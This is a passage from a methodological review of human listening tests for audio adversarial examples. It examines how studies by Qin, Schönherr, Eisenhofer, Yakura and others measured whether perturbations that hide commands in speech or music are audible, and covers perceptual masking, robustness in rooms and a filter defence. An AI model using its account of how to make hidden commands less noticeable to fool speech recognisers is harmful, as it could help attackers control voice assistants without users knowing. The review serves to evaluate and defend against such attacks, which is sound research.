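In the 1980s, audio engineers argued over listening tests of amplifiers. Leventhal (1986), in *Type 1 and Type 2 Errors in the Statistical Analysis of Listening Tests*, warned that small tests carry a high risk of calling audible differences inaudible, and called this a systematic bias against people who believe the differences are audible. In the hi-fi magazine Stereophile, Leventhal gave the example of a 16-trial test that requires 12 correct answers for significance at the 5% level. A listener who is right 60% of the time will fail it 83% of the time. Hydrogenaudio Knowledgebase,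 a hobbyists' wiki, sets a stricter threshold of 13 out of 16, which the same listener will miss 93% of the time.

These rules make sense for someone who claims to hear a difference and has to prove it. But authors who claim that a perturbation is imperceptible benefit when a test detects no difference, so a small study makes their claim easier to support. In Stereophile, Leventhal objected when a tester treated a non-significant result from a small study as confirmation that good amplifiers sound much alike, and he asked researchers to report the power of their tests.

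### Equivalence testing

A large enough test can show that the true score is close to 50%, though no test can prove that it is exactly 50%. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the lowest score that would count as a meaningful difference, and then tries to rule out every score at or above it.

Suppose the margin is 55%, which corresponds to detecting a tenth of the perturbations and guessing on the rest. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and claims equivalence only if its upper end is below 55%. This carries a 5% risk of wrongly claiming equivalence when the true score is at the margin. For 110 correct answers out of 200, the upper end is about 61%, so the researcher can't claim equivalence. Even 100 out of 200, which is exactly chance, gives an upper end of about 56%, which is still too high.

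With 620 independent trials, the perturbation passes if listeners answer 320 or fewer correctly. If they are guessing, this happens about 80% of the time. Unlike a test for a difference, an equivalence test is harder to pass when the study is small.

A score can also be significantly above chance but below the margin. In 10,000 trials, 5,200 correct answers give an interval from about 51% to 53%. Listeners can detect the perturbation, but less often than the researcher decided in advance would matter. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can make any result pass by setting it wide enough.

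The margin should apply to more than the overall average. An average of 55% could mean that everyone hears a tenth of the perturbations, or that one person in ten hears all of them and the rest hear none. In the second case, some people plainly hear the perturbations, so the researcher should report the scores for each listener and each clip as well.

An equivalence test still needs the anchors the ITU recommends. A thousand trials on laptop loudspeakers in a noisy office could give a narrow interval around 50% for a perturbation that anyone would hear through headphones.

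### When answers are not independent

These sample sizes assume that the answers are independent. In practice, each listener judges many clips and many listeners judge the same clip. Suppose 20 people each judge the same ten clips, and one of these contains an audible click. All 20 get that clip right. They guess on the other nine and get about 90 of those 180 answers right. The total is 110 out of 200, or 55% as before, but only one clip raised the score above chance. Another ten clips from the same attack might include none with an audible click, or three.

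Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of answers per clip and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same clip. With m = 20 and a ρ of only 0.1, 200 answers are equivalent to about 69 independent ones, and the interval around 55% widens to about 43% to 67%. Recruiting 200 people for the same ten clips would give a precise result for those clips but reveal little about other clips.

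Schwarzer and colleagues allowed for both kinds of dependence in their ABX test, in which every participant heard the same 12 pairs. They used a two-way bootstrap, which draws random samples of listeners and clips many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average score each time. The spread of these averages shows how much the score might vary with different people and clips. The researchers point out that an ordinary t-test would understate the uncertainty.

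The wider interval is correct, but in a test for a difference it makes a non-significant result more likely, so a careful analysis can make an imperceptibility claim look stronger. This explains how a 59% average in the study could count as not significantly above chance. In an equivalence test, the wider interval makes the claim harder to support.

### Choices that change the result

Headphones keep out some of the room noise and echo that could mask a faint perturbation. ITU notes that some flaws are easier to hear through headphones and others through loudspeakers, and recommends a pre-test to choose between them. For MUSHRA, ITU requires that everyone in a session use one or the other. Eisenhofer and colleagues let online participants use either, but asked which they had used to include it in the analysis.

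The playback level determines how far a perturbation rises above the threshold in quiet, and BS.1116 fixes that level. A standard signal 18 dB below a digital file's maximum must reach the listener at 78 dB on a scale weighted to approximate the ear's sensitivity. The ITU also limits background noise to far below the level in an ordinary office. Online participants set their own volume in rooms the researcher cannot check, so an online study cannot report a sound pressure level.

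People forget the fine detail of a sound within seconds, so the ITU recommends letting listeners switch between versions almost instantly, with a fade of about 40 milliseconds to avoid clicks, and repeat a clip as often as they like. MUSHRA listeners may loop a stretch as short as half a second, which lets them concentrate on one pause between words. If a test plays two ten-second clips only once each, the results depend partly on memory. Schwarzer and colleagues shortened their clips to five seconds after people in a pilot struggled to compare ten-second ones.

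Training teaches people what to listen for. Under BS.1116, listeners hear all the test material beforehand, preferably in small groups where they can discuss the flaws they notice. The ITU writes that this can turn some initially weak listeners into experts for the test. Telling listeners after each trial whether they were right can have a similar effect, so scores may rise during the test. Comparing early and late trials would show this rise, which an average over all trials would hide.

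The ITU recommends using only expert listeners to test small impairments, and does not intend their results to represent the general public. Expert listeners suit a claim that a perturbation is imperceptible, since the claim fails if skilled people can hear it. A claim that ordinary people do not notice the perturbation should be tested on ordinary people who have no training and have not been warned about it.

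Researchers should choose clips that make their claim hard to support. To show that attacks on their defence are audible, Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the adversarial examples with the highest SNR. Researchers claiming imperceptibility should test the recordings with long pauses or the lowest quality scores. The ITU requires "critical" material that exposes a system's weaknesses, and warns that tests without it will fail to reveal differences.

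Online recruitment makes it cheaper to collect hundreds of answers, but researchers have less control over participants' equipment and attention. Eisenhofer and colleagues barred mobile phones and excluded people who could not tell the anchor from the original. Such checks remove careless participants, but a conscientious person with poor loudspeakers can still pass them.

### Checklist for reading a study

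- Did listeners compare the altered clip with the original, or hear it alone?
- Did the test include identical pairs or clean clips, and how often did people report a difference in those?
- Could the same people, on the same equipment, detect a faint perturbation that is known to be audible?
- How many listeners and how many different clips were there, and did the analysis allow for repeated use of both?
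- What is the upper end of the confidence interval, and what share of truly detected perturbations does it allow?
- Did the authors set a margin before the test, or rely on a non-significant result?
- Did any single listener or clip score far above chance?
- Who chose the clips, and did they include quiet recordings and pauses?
- What did people listen on, at what level, and could they replay the clips?

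## What listeners detect when they compare recordings

Most listening tests of audio attacks play the altered file directly, through headphones or computer loudspeakers. This makes a perturbation easiest to hide, because δ does not have to remain effective after being played across a room and recorded by a microphone. Even so, listeners who could compare the altered recording with the original usually heard a difference more often than guessing or false alarms would explain, even when the perturbation was masked. They detected unmasked perturbations more often still.

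### Whether people still follow the words

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people from their university to type what they heard in 21 clips, which they played over headphones in a soundproof chamber and could replay as often as they liked. Nine clips were unaltered sentences from the Wall Street Journal, nine were adversarial examples made with masking offsets of 0, 20 or 40 dB, and three contained only the perturbation. Everyone heard the same sentences but in randomly assigned versions, so that a difficult sentence would not raise the error rate of only one condition. The word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the adversarial examples. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, which helps explain the errors on unaltered speech.

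Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation alone. The listeners' transcripts had an error rate far above 100% when scored against the attacker's text, and the only matches were short words such as "is" and "the" that the original sentences also contained. This is good evidence that the command stayed hidden, but it has little bearing on whether people heard noise.

A browser survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues shows that transcription can miss perturbations that listeners notice when they compare recordings. They recruited 25 colleagues and friends, who each typed out one version of a sentence. Everyone got the words right, including the people who heard a version with a norm-limited perturbation, which is constrained by its size instead of by masking. But in another part of the survey, nobody who compared such a version with the original called the two identical. One person heard the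 word "please" in a norm-limited perturbation whose target was "Please open the door".

*SirenAttack* (2019) reports a still easier test. Online workers heard 20 clean and 20 altered recordings of single-word commands and chose each word from a list of ten. Nobody heard an altered clip as the attacker's word, and the researchers concluded that the attack has little effect on human perception. But a listener can recognise "stop" through a lot of hiss, especially when choosing from only ten words. The workers also answered whether they heard anything abnormal, with "a little noisy" and "noisy" among the options. That question comes closer to measuring audibility, but the answers are informative only when compared with those for the clean clips, which may also have had background noise.

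Schwarzer and colleagues also used transcription to test their attack, which aims to make a denoiser's output unintelligible. Listeners understood the attacked recordings reasonably well but almost nothing in the denoiser's output. The listeners did not transcribe the untouched recordings, so the test cannot show whether the perturbation itself made them miss any words.

### Hearing a clip on its own

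Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and dropped three who failed questions with obvious answers. They asked participants to wear headphones, let them replay the clips, and did not explain the purpose of the study. Each person did 20 tasks of a single type. The clips came from 100 randomly chosen sentences. For each sentence, they also made an adversarial example with Carlini and Wagner's norm-limited method, using the same target text.

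One group heard single clips and reported whether there was any background noise. They reported noise in 19% of the original clips, 23% of the masked ones and 66% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between the original and masked clips was not statistically significant. Qin and colleagues do not give the number of answers for each kind of clip, but if they divided people and clips evenly, each percentage rests on about 170 answers. In that case, the true rate for masked clips could be anywhere from about 5 points lower than for the originals to 13 points higher. The result is consistent with a perturbation that most people don't notice, and also with one that a tenth of listeners notice.

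In the survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues, listeners judged whether a single clip was clean or had unusual noise, artefacts or manipulations. They called 82% of the originals clean, 36% of the masked examples and 14% of the norm-limited ones. The masked examples did much worse than those of Qin and colleagues, although both groups used thresholds derived from the MPEG model. This may be partly because the question mentioned manipulations and the participants may have known what their friends and colleagues worked on. The perturbations were also strong, with an average SNR of 7.06 dB, so δ had about a fifth of the power of the speech.

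The norm-limited examples in the same survey had an average SNR of 22.74 dB, so the masked perturbations were about 37 times as powerful. Listeners still called the masked examples clean more than twice as often, which shows that SNR can rank two attacks in the wrong order by audibility.

### Comparing a clip with the original

A second group of listeners in the study by Qin and colleagues heard pairs of clips and reported whether the two were identical. They judged the clips identical in 85% of truly identical pairs, 76% of pairs with a masked perturbation and 24% of pairs with a Carlini and Wagner perturbation. Listeners therefore reported a difference in 24% of the masked pairs, but false alarms could account for about 15 of those percentage points, because listeners also reported a difference in 15% of the identical pairs.

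A third group chose the more natural of two clips, knowing that one was a modified version of the other. They chose the original over the masked clip 66% of the time. Qin and colleagues describe this as 16% better than random guessing, but correcting for guessing gives a detection rate of 32%.

This group chose the original over Carlini and Wagner's examples 82% of the time, and the masked version over them 83% of the time. Qin and colleagues take these nearly equal figures as support for their method, but the support is weak because listeners will choose any cleaner clip over one with obvious noise, even if the cleaner clip is imperfect.

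The sensitivity measure d′ makes the two tasks comparable. For Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, the pooled answers give a d′ of about 1.3 both for single clips and for choosing the original. For the masked perturbations, d′ is 0.14 for single clips and 0.58 with the original. Having the original greatly increased listeners' sensitivity to the faint noise but not to the obvious noise. These figures are rough, because different people did the two tasks and pooling hides differences between individuals, but they suggest that a test without the original underestimates detectability most when the perturbation is faint.

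In their abstract, Qin and colleagues call the examples "effectively imperceptible (verified through a human study)". The single-clip result is evidence that people do not notice the perturbation, but the 66% preference for the original contradicts the paper's strict definition of imperceptible.

Ettenhofer and colleagues repeated both comparison tasks. Their listeners judged 90% of identical pairs, 44% of masked pairs and none of the norm-limited pairs to be identical. When asked to pick the original, they were right 80% of the time for both kinds of perturbation. For the masked pairs, this is consistent with the first task, since a listener who heard a difference in 56% of pairs, always chose correctly in those and guessed in the rest would score 78%. For the norm-limited pairs, the 80% score understates how audible the perturbations were. Listeners heard a difference every time but chose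 the wrong clip a fifth of the time, presumably because they did not know which sound belonged to the original recording.

Each task had only two clips per condition, so each percentage is based on about 50 answers and is weak evidence about other clips. People listened on phones or computers wherever they happened to be, and 64% wore headphones. The survey played its clips through SoundCloud, whose player displays the waveform, and the perturbation was strong enough that some people may have seen a difference in the pauses as well as heard one.

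### The strictest threshold and the most practised ears

Schwarzer and colleagues ran the most demanding test of a masked perturbation, an ABX test with the thresholds lowered by 16 dB. The listeners, 15 audio and multimedia researchers at an industrial laboratory, averaged 59% correct over the 12 pairs. They used their own devices, and headphones were recommended but not required.

That is about 106 right answers out of 180. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce a score at least this high about 1% of the time. But everyone judged the same 12 pairs, and the analysis that allows for this gave a one-sided lower limit of 47.8%, which is below chance. The researchers acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found a significant difference, and they call the result preliminary support for imperceptibility.

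The lower limit of the interval is 11 points below the average score of 59%. If the upper limit is about as far above it, the true score could be 70%, which would mean that listeners detected 40% of the perturbations. In an ABX test, a score of 59% also corresponds to a d′ of about 1, which is higher than the d′ of 0.58 that corresponds to the 66% in the study by Qin and colleagues. The interval is too wide to show that the perturbations were easier to hear, but the lower percentage is not evidence that they were harder to hear.

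The scores varied a lot between participants and between clips. With 12 pairs each, someone who only guesses will usually get between 3 and 9 right, or 25% to 75%. A listener would need 10 right answers to stand out, and there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one of 15 guessers would reach that score by luck. Telling which listeners can hear a difference would take more trials for each person.

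The choice of clips may also have helped the attack. All of them had echo and background noise 30 or 50 dB below the speech. The study's other experiments included nearly clean speech without echo, where the masking offset mattered most, but the listening test did not.

### Rating the altered version

Schönherr and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA test in the soundproof chamber. Thirty people rated versions of nine recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set included the hidden original, adversarial examples with offsets of 0, 20 and 40 dB, and one made without a masking threshold, which served as the poor-quality anchor. The researchers excluded three people's ratings under the usual screening rules.

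Masking improved the ratings. The anchor scored lowest in all nine sets, and its average was significantly lower than that of the masked versions. But listeners almost always gave the hidden original 100 points and usually rated the masked versions lower, so they could tell them apart. In one birdsong set, the masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original.

The screening works slightly against the attack. It removes anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 in more than 15% of sets, which means two or more of the nine. A listener who could not hear the difference could fail this rule by marking down the wrong clip. The screening removed only three of 30 people, so this could not have changed the overall result much.

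Schönherr and colleagues argue that comparing recordings is a stricter test than a real attack, in which the listener has no original. They are right, and this is a reason to claim that people will not notice the perturbation, which is weaker than claiming that they cannot hear it.

The next table compares these results with those of two studies covered below. A higher figure means that listeners detected more, except in the rows for ratings and transcription.

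| Study and task | Listeners | Unaltered clip or guessing | Perturbation without masking | Masked perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, noise reported in one clip | 77 over three tasks | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, one clip not called clean | 25 | 18% | 86% | 64% |
| Qin and colleagues, pair not called identical | as above | 15% | 76% | 24% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, pair not called identical | 25 | 10% | 100% | 56% |
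| Lin and colleagues, pair called different | 35 | at most 29% for any pair | at most 29% for any pair | not tested |
| Qin and colleagues, original chosen from a pair | as above | 50% | 82% | 66% |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, original chosen from a pair | 25 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, ABX | 15 | 50% | not tested | 59% |
| Schönherr and colleagues, word error rate | 22 | 12.59% | not tested | 12.61% |
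| Schönherr and colleagues, MUSHRA rating | 27 | almost always 100 | lowest | in between |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues, MUSHRA rating | 355 | original included | clearly worse than masked | better than unmasked |

### Perturbations with only a size limit

Lin and colleagues used no masking threshold, yet few of their listeners heard a difference. The researchers kept the largest sample of δ more than 30 dB below the peak of the speech. The 35 listeners could replay the pairs and take as long as they liked, but got between 8 and 17 of the 30 answers right. The researchers concluded that the perturbations were probably imperceptible.

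That conclusion rests on the flawed guessing score of 15, and one listener may have heard some of the perturbations. Nine pairs were identical, so the listener with 17 right answers must have correctly reported a difference in at least 8 of the 21 altered pairs. The published totals don't show whether that listener also reported differences in the identical pairs, which would suggest guessing. But the perturbations were faint, since no pair drew more than ten reports from 35 people.

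This attack was easier than the others. It only had to shift three quality ratings predicted by a neural network, whereas an attack on a speech recogniser has to make it output a sentence. Two of the three collections of recordings were also noisy speech, which could hide δ without a masking formula.

A similar limit gave the opposite result for universal perturbations, each of which has to work on many different recordings. Vadillo and Santana (2020) studied how people perceive these perturbations in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*. The study had 36 participants, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on the cybersecurity research site SoS-VO. Earlier researchers had treated distortion below −32 dB, measured by the ratio of the peaks, as acceptable, but listeners can easily detect perturbations under that limit,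 according to the paper's demonstration page.

The page gives two figures for each example, one by the usual measure and one by the researchers' own. One example is at −35 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB by theirs, while another is at −30 dB and −13 dB, so the measures rank these two perturbations in opposite order. According to the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo and Santana's university, their method considers the parts of a recording where people are most likely to detect a perturbation. Vadillo adds that the problem remains open and that different types of audio will probably need different metrics.

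The contrast with the study by Lin and colleagues probably comes from where the perturbation's energy falls. A universal perturbation cannot follow the loud and quiet passages of a recording that the attacker has never seen, so some of it will fall in the pauses. A perturbation made for one recording can avoid the pauses even without a masking formula, particularly if the optimiser also has to keep the altered spectrum close to the original, as in Lin and colleagues' study.

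### Where masked perturbations hide

If masked perturbations work because a recogniser responds to sounds that people cannot hear, removing those sounds should disable the attack. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this on Kaldi, the recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues had attacked. Their filter sets to zero every time-frequency cell of the input that is below the MPEG-1 threshold, and discards everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz. They then retrained the recogniser on filtered speech. An adjustable margin makes the filter stricter, so a margin of 6 dB also removes components up to 6 dB above the threshold.

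Ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90% on normal speech and 8.74% on filtered speech, so it had been using components that, according to the formula, nobody can hear. The retrained recogniser did almost as well without them, with an error rate of 6.10% on filtered speech.

The masked attack by Schönherr and colleagues never succeeded against the filtered recogniser. Eisenhofer and colleagues then built a stronger attack that accounts for the filter when calculating how to change the audio. They tested it on 50 spoken sentences of about five seconds, with "send secret financial report" as the target transcription. For each sentence, they ran the attack with four different step sizes and kept the least noisy success. They measured the noise by segmental SNR, where a negative value means that the perturbation is stronger than the speech in an average frame.

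| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter with a 0 dB margin | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter with a 6 dB margin | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter with a 9 dB margin | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Filter with a 12 dB margin | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter with a 14 dB margin | 0 | none |

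This work's headline figure is the 24.33 dB of extra noise that the filter forces attackers to add. That figure compares the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi with the attack on the filter at a 12 dB margin, where only two attacks succeeded. At a 0 dB margin, which removes only what the formula classifies as inaudible, the attack always succeeded and needed just 2.4 dB more noise than the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Most of the extra noise at the higher margins came from filtering out components that people can hear, which leaves the attacker fewer components to use. The filtering also raised the recogniser's error rate on ordinary speech, to 7.83% at a 14 dB margin.

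To check that people heard the extra noise, Eisenhofer and colleagues ran a MUSHRA test with 355 online participants. For each of two speech, two music and two birdsong recordings, participants rated the original, an anchor, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on the filtered recogniser with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. They could easily distinguish the attacks on the filtered recogniser from both the original and the masked attack. Which version they heard explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong.

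Those percentages include the differences between the original, the anchor and everything else, so they would be high even if two of the attacks sounded alike. The researchers also needed recordings on which all four attacks had worked. Only two speech recordings met that condition at a 12 dB margin, so the two speech sets must have used those. People with headphones gave slightly higher ratings than people with loudspeakers. One would expect the reverse if the noise had been too faint to hear without headphones. The test is strong evidence that listeners hear loud noise, but it was not designed to find the point at which they stop hearing it.

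The experiment, together with the failure of the masked attack, supports the idea that much of a masked perturbation's effect on the recogniser comes from sound below the calculated threshold. It does not show how audible an attack on the filtered recogniser has to be, because the stronger attack calculates which changes will pass the filter but does not favour the places where the recording would mask them best. An attacker who kept δ just above the threshold might find changes that pass the filter but that most people do not hear, especially where the formula sets the threshold too low.

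### Why people still heard masked perturbations

One reason is that several of the attacks, including those of Schönherr's and Qin's groups, penalized δ above the threshold but did not prevent it from going there. Ettenhofer and colleagues started with a penalty so weak that the attack would succeed on any recording, however much noise that took, and strengthened it only after a run of successes. The penalty therefore stayed weak on recordings that were hard to attack, and the versions played to listeners contained more noise.

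A perturbation below the calculated threshold may still be audible, because the formula sets the threshold too high when δ spreads over many neighbouring frequencies. The 59% score in the test by Schwarzer and colleagues does not show whether lowering the thresholds by 16 dB was enough. Testing the same clips at several offsets with the same listeners would show how quickly detection falls as the threshold drops. Comparing the 59% with the score from Qin and colleagues cannot show this, because the attacks, recordings, listeners and tasks all differed.

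How audible a perturbation is also depends on the recording. Schönherr and colleagues recommend hiding commands in music or birdsong, partly because an attack on speech also has to suppress the words already there. However, when Eisenhofer and colleagues ran a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi, it succeeded on only 3 of 50 music clips and 5 of 50 birdsong clips, although the perturbations were much weaker in music than in speech, with a mean segmental SNR of 28.1 dB compared with 8.7 dB. A researcher who reports only the successful attacks will therefore have examples with quiet perturbations, and may leave out the recordings that would have needed more noise.

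Listeners in the study by Qin and colleagues also improved without training. They were about 3% better at telling adversarial examples from clean audio in the second half of their 20 tasks than in the first, a small but statistically significant gain after a few minutes with unfamiliar sounds. They could also turn up the volume to listen to the quiet passages. An attack has an advantage over these test conditions if people hear the file only once, at an ordinary volume.

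## What listeners notice after loudspeaker playback or without warning

When an attacker plays an altered recording aloud instead of sending the file straight to a model, the perturbation has to still work after passing through the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, so it usually has to be stronger. However, the people in the room have no original to compare it with and no particular reason to listen closely.

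### Why a room calls for a stronger perturbation

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and a microphone adds its own noise. The microphone also picks up reflections from walls and furniture slightly after the direct sound. These delayed copies reinforce the direct sound at some frequencies and partly cancel it at others, in a pattern that changes when the microphone moves. Such changes destroy the fine details that a perturbation made for direct input depends on. All of Qin and colleagues' masked examples fooled Lingvo as files, but none did after passing through simulated rooms. Carlini and Wagner's examples also failed every time.

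Engineers simulate a room with its impulse response, the sound that reaches the microphone when the loudspeaker emits a single click. Convolving a recording with this response adds up the delayed, weakened copies of the recording that reach the microphone. Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 random room responses and searched for perturbations that worked across them. A change that helps the attack in one room may hinder it in another, so a perturbation that works in many rooms needs more energy. Once a perturbation worked in a single room, they raised the limit on its largest sample by 300 on the 16-bit scale and required it to work in several rooms at once. Raising the limit by 400 instead increased the success rate from 63% to 65% but made the perturbation more audible.

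Simulated rooms are still easier for attacks than real ones. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that real equipment also introduces nonlinear distortion, automatic volume control and audio compression, any of which could weaken the perturbation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not work fully over the air. Protopopov (2026) writes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically hear attacks that work over the air.

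### How a room changes the masking

Convolution with a room's response multiplies each frequency of a sound by a fixed factor. If the recording and the perturbation come from the same loudspeaker, the ratio between them at each frequency therefore stays the same. But a masker and the sound it hides often lie at different frequencies, which the room may scale by different factors.

In the worked example of an 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, the threshold at 1,200 Hz was 57.1 dB. Suppose the room weakens 1,000 Hz by 5 dB and strengthens 1,200 Hz by 5 dB at the listener's seat. The masker drops to 75 dB, which lowers the threshold at 1,200 Hz to 49.9 dB. A perturbation that was at the old threshold rises to 62.1 dB, about 12 dB above the new one. If the room did the reverse at another seat, the perturbation would be about 12 dB below the threshold there, so a listener could hear it from the first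 seat but not from the second.

Echoes also carry the speech into the pauses, where it can mask faint sounds, but they carry the perturbation there too. Steady background noise in the room helps the attacker more, because it masks faint sounds without adding to the perturbation.

Qin and colleagues calculated the masking threshold from the original recording, since the threshold of the echoing version changes with every room. They argue that the two constraints have similar effects because the room multiplies both spectra by the same response. This argument holds when the perturbation and masker are at the same frequency, but not for the pair in the example. They also assume that most of the energy of the room's response arrives within one 128-millisecond frame.

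Schwarzer and colleagues handled this more accurately, but for one known room at a time. They calculated the masking threshold from the recording with the room's echo and required the perturbation, also altered by the room, to stay below it. This describes what someone sitting beside the microphone would hear. The attack worked on three of the four denoisers, but only after the researchers lowered the thresholds by 6 dB instead of 12, which doubled the permitted amplitude. They could then hear slight crackling in the speech.

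They expect the crackling to be barely noticeable in real settings. This may be right, but their listeners never judged the room version. The ABX test, in which listeners averaged 59%, used direct playback and thresholds lowered by 16 dB, 10 dB stricter than in the room version.

### What people heard in the room-proof examples

Qin and colleagues repeated their three listening tasks with examples made to work in simulated rooms. One set limited only the size of the perturbation, and the other also used the masking penalty. The set-up was unchanged, so people listened through headphones and presumably heard no added room echo.

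| Task | Unaltered clip or guessing | Robust, masked | Robust, not masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reported in one clip | 6% | 83% | 100% |
| Original chosen from a pair | 50% | 89% | 97% |
| Pair judged different | no figure | 71% | 95% |

Masking still helped, since people who compared the two kinds of robust example directly said the masked one had less distortion 91% of the time. But the 83% for masked robust examples is far above the 23% for masked examples made for direct input, and the comparison with unaltered clips widens the gap. Sensitivity in single-clip detection, measured as d′ to allow for false alarms, rose from 0.14 to about 2.5. The attack also worked less often, producing the attacker's exact sentence in the simulated test rooms only about 50% of the time. For 19% of the robust examples, the researchers could not add the masking penalty without losing the robustness.

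A listener's answer depends on context, as the results for unaltered clips show. In the earlier study, people reported noise in 19% of clean recordings, three times as often as here. Qin and colleagues attributed the difference to the other clips people heard, since clean speech was easier to recognise after some obviously noisy examples. A listener could therefore report the same faint hiss in one session and not in another.

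### Hearing a sound and noticing it

Listeners notice a perturbation only if they can hear it, are paying attention, and have some idea of what the recording should sound like. People can hear a refrigerator all evening without noticing it, and they put up with poor phone lines. A perturbation can therefore be well above the masking threshold and still go unnoticed.

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* makes a form of this argument aimed at attackers, rejecting imperceptibility as a goal.

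That 2021 paper points out that people may still detect an attack when the change is imperceptible. It proposes "surreptitious" examples instead, which must appear normal at every stage where someone might check.

Listeners can also hear a sound clearly and take it for something ordinary. In the *PhantomSound* (2023) study, 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while perturbations played at four distances. They could report hearing a normal noise, hearing something strange, or understanding what it said. At short range most of them heard the perturbation, but fewer than half called it strange, and at two metres the share who did fell to 10%. Sound gets quieter with distance, so the drop may have occurred as much because the perturbation was harder to hear as because it seemed less suspicious.

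Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvReverb*, shaped the perturbation to imitate room echo, reasoning that people accept echo as natural. Thirty volunteers heard clips from a loudspeaker half a metre away and through earphones. They scored each of 96 clips from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a noisy adversarial example. The researchers summarised the scores as equal error rates, for which guessing gives 50%. The d′ values below are approximations calculated from those rates.

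| Perturbation | Equal error rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ limit | 7% | 3.0 |
| L2 penalty | 6% | 3.1 |
| Masking threshold, as in Qin and colleagues | 28% | 1.2 |
| Masking threshold, adapted to pass Eisenhofer and colleagues' filter | 7% | 3.0 |
| Imitation echo | 37% | 0.7 |
| Imitation echo, adapted to pass the filter | 22% | 1.5 |

Listeners who knew what to listen for could tell the masked examples from clean clips fairly well without hearing the two side by side, although Chen and colleagues describe the examples as having excellent stealthiness. The perturbations were only strong enough to work as direct input, so versions that still worked after loudspeaker playback in a room would probably have been easier to notice.

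For the imitation echo, the clean clips were recordings with a real room's echo added. Relative to the untouched recordings, the altered speech had an SNR below −4 dB, and speech with ordinary echo had a similarly low SNR. The 37% result therefore shows only that people had trouble telling one kind of echo from another.

### Increasingly revealing questions

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid short phrases in four-second clips of music by Bach and Owl City. They designed the clips to survive playback, and DeepSpeech transcribed the hidden phrase in all ten plays from a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. To suit the equipment, they limited the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, which includes the frequencies where the ear is most sensitive.

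They then recruited 25 people online for each clip and played it to them three times. After the first hearing, the researchers asked whether listeners had heard anything abnormal. After the second, they told listeners that the clip contained a voice and asked for any words they had heard. After the third, they listed eight phrases and asked which one was in the clip.

| Music and hidden phrase | SNR | Heard something abnormal | Chose the right phrase |
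|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% | 4% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% | 4% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% | 4% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% | 4% |
| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% | 8% |
| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% | 0% |

Nobody heard the hidden phrase, even after learning that there was a voice. When shown a list of eight phrases, most of the 150 participants said they were not sure. Of the 46 who picked a phrase, six were right, which is about what blind guessing would produce. This is good evidence that the phrases were not intelligible.

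Listeners who cannot transcribe a command may still hear something speech-like in it. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) studied synthetic commands that earlier listeners had described as meaningless noise. People who could not transcribe these commands could still tell them from closely matched sounds that were not speech. They could also complete common phrases that began in the distorted speech and solve simple sums posed in it. Asking listeners for a full transcription, or even for a choice among phrases with an easy "not sure" option, can miss this partial understanding.

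Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their examples are "almost unnoticeable to humans", but 66 of the 150 people (44%) reported something abnormal in response to the opening question. Some of these reports may be false alarms, and the researchers did not play unaltered clips to find out how many. Because 25 people heard each clip, an observed rate of 48% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

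In the Bach clip with an SNR of 0.2 dB, the perturbation had almost as much power as the music, yet 13 of 25 people found nothing abnormal. They almost certainly heard it but probably took the result for a poor recording, as some of those who did complain seem to have done. One compared a clip to a bad Skype call, another thought the music "a bit fuzzy", and a third heard birds in the background. SNR did not predict these reports well. The clip with the highest SNR drew more of them than two clips with stronger perturbations.

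The survey tested perturbations made for loudspeaker playback, but participants heard the files on their own equipment, so it did not measure what people would notice in a room. Yakura and Sakuma also cite the listening test for CommanderSong, in which about 65% of participants noticed abnormal noise but only 2.2% realised that the words had changed.

### Calling the music normal

In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can physically hear a sound and still ignore it if nothing about it attracts attention. This is a different group from the one behind *Disappeared Command*. They choose a passage of music whose masking threshold best covers the command, and they penalise sharp irregularities in the perturbation because they think smooth noise fades into the background. They say dense electronic music hides larger perturbations than soft piano.

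*Hearing Without Noticing?* reports a user study with 200 participants. According to its abstract, 55.6% mistook the versions made for physical playback for benign audio, an improvement of over 20% on existing methods. The conference slides give the participants' answer as "normal music" and add that participants detected speech in 10.37% of responses, compared with over 43% for a baseline attack. The researchers also cite two earlier attacks. Only 10.78% of users thought the clips from one were normal, and 46% of participants could identify the hidden commands in the other. Those studies used different clips and participants, so the comparison with the baseline in the same study is better evidence.

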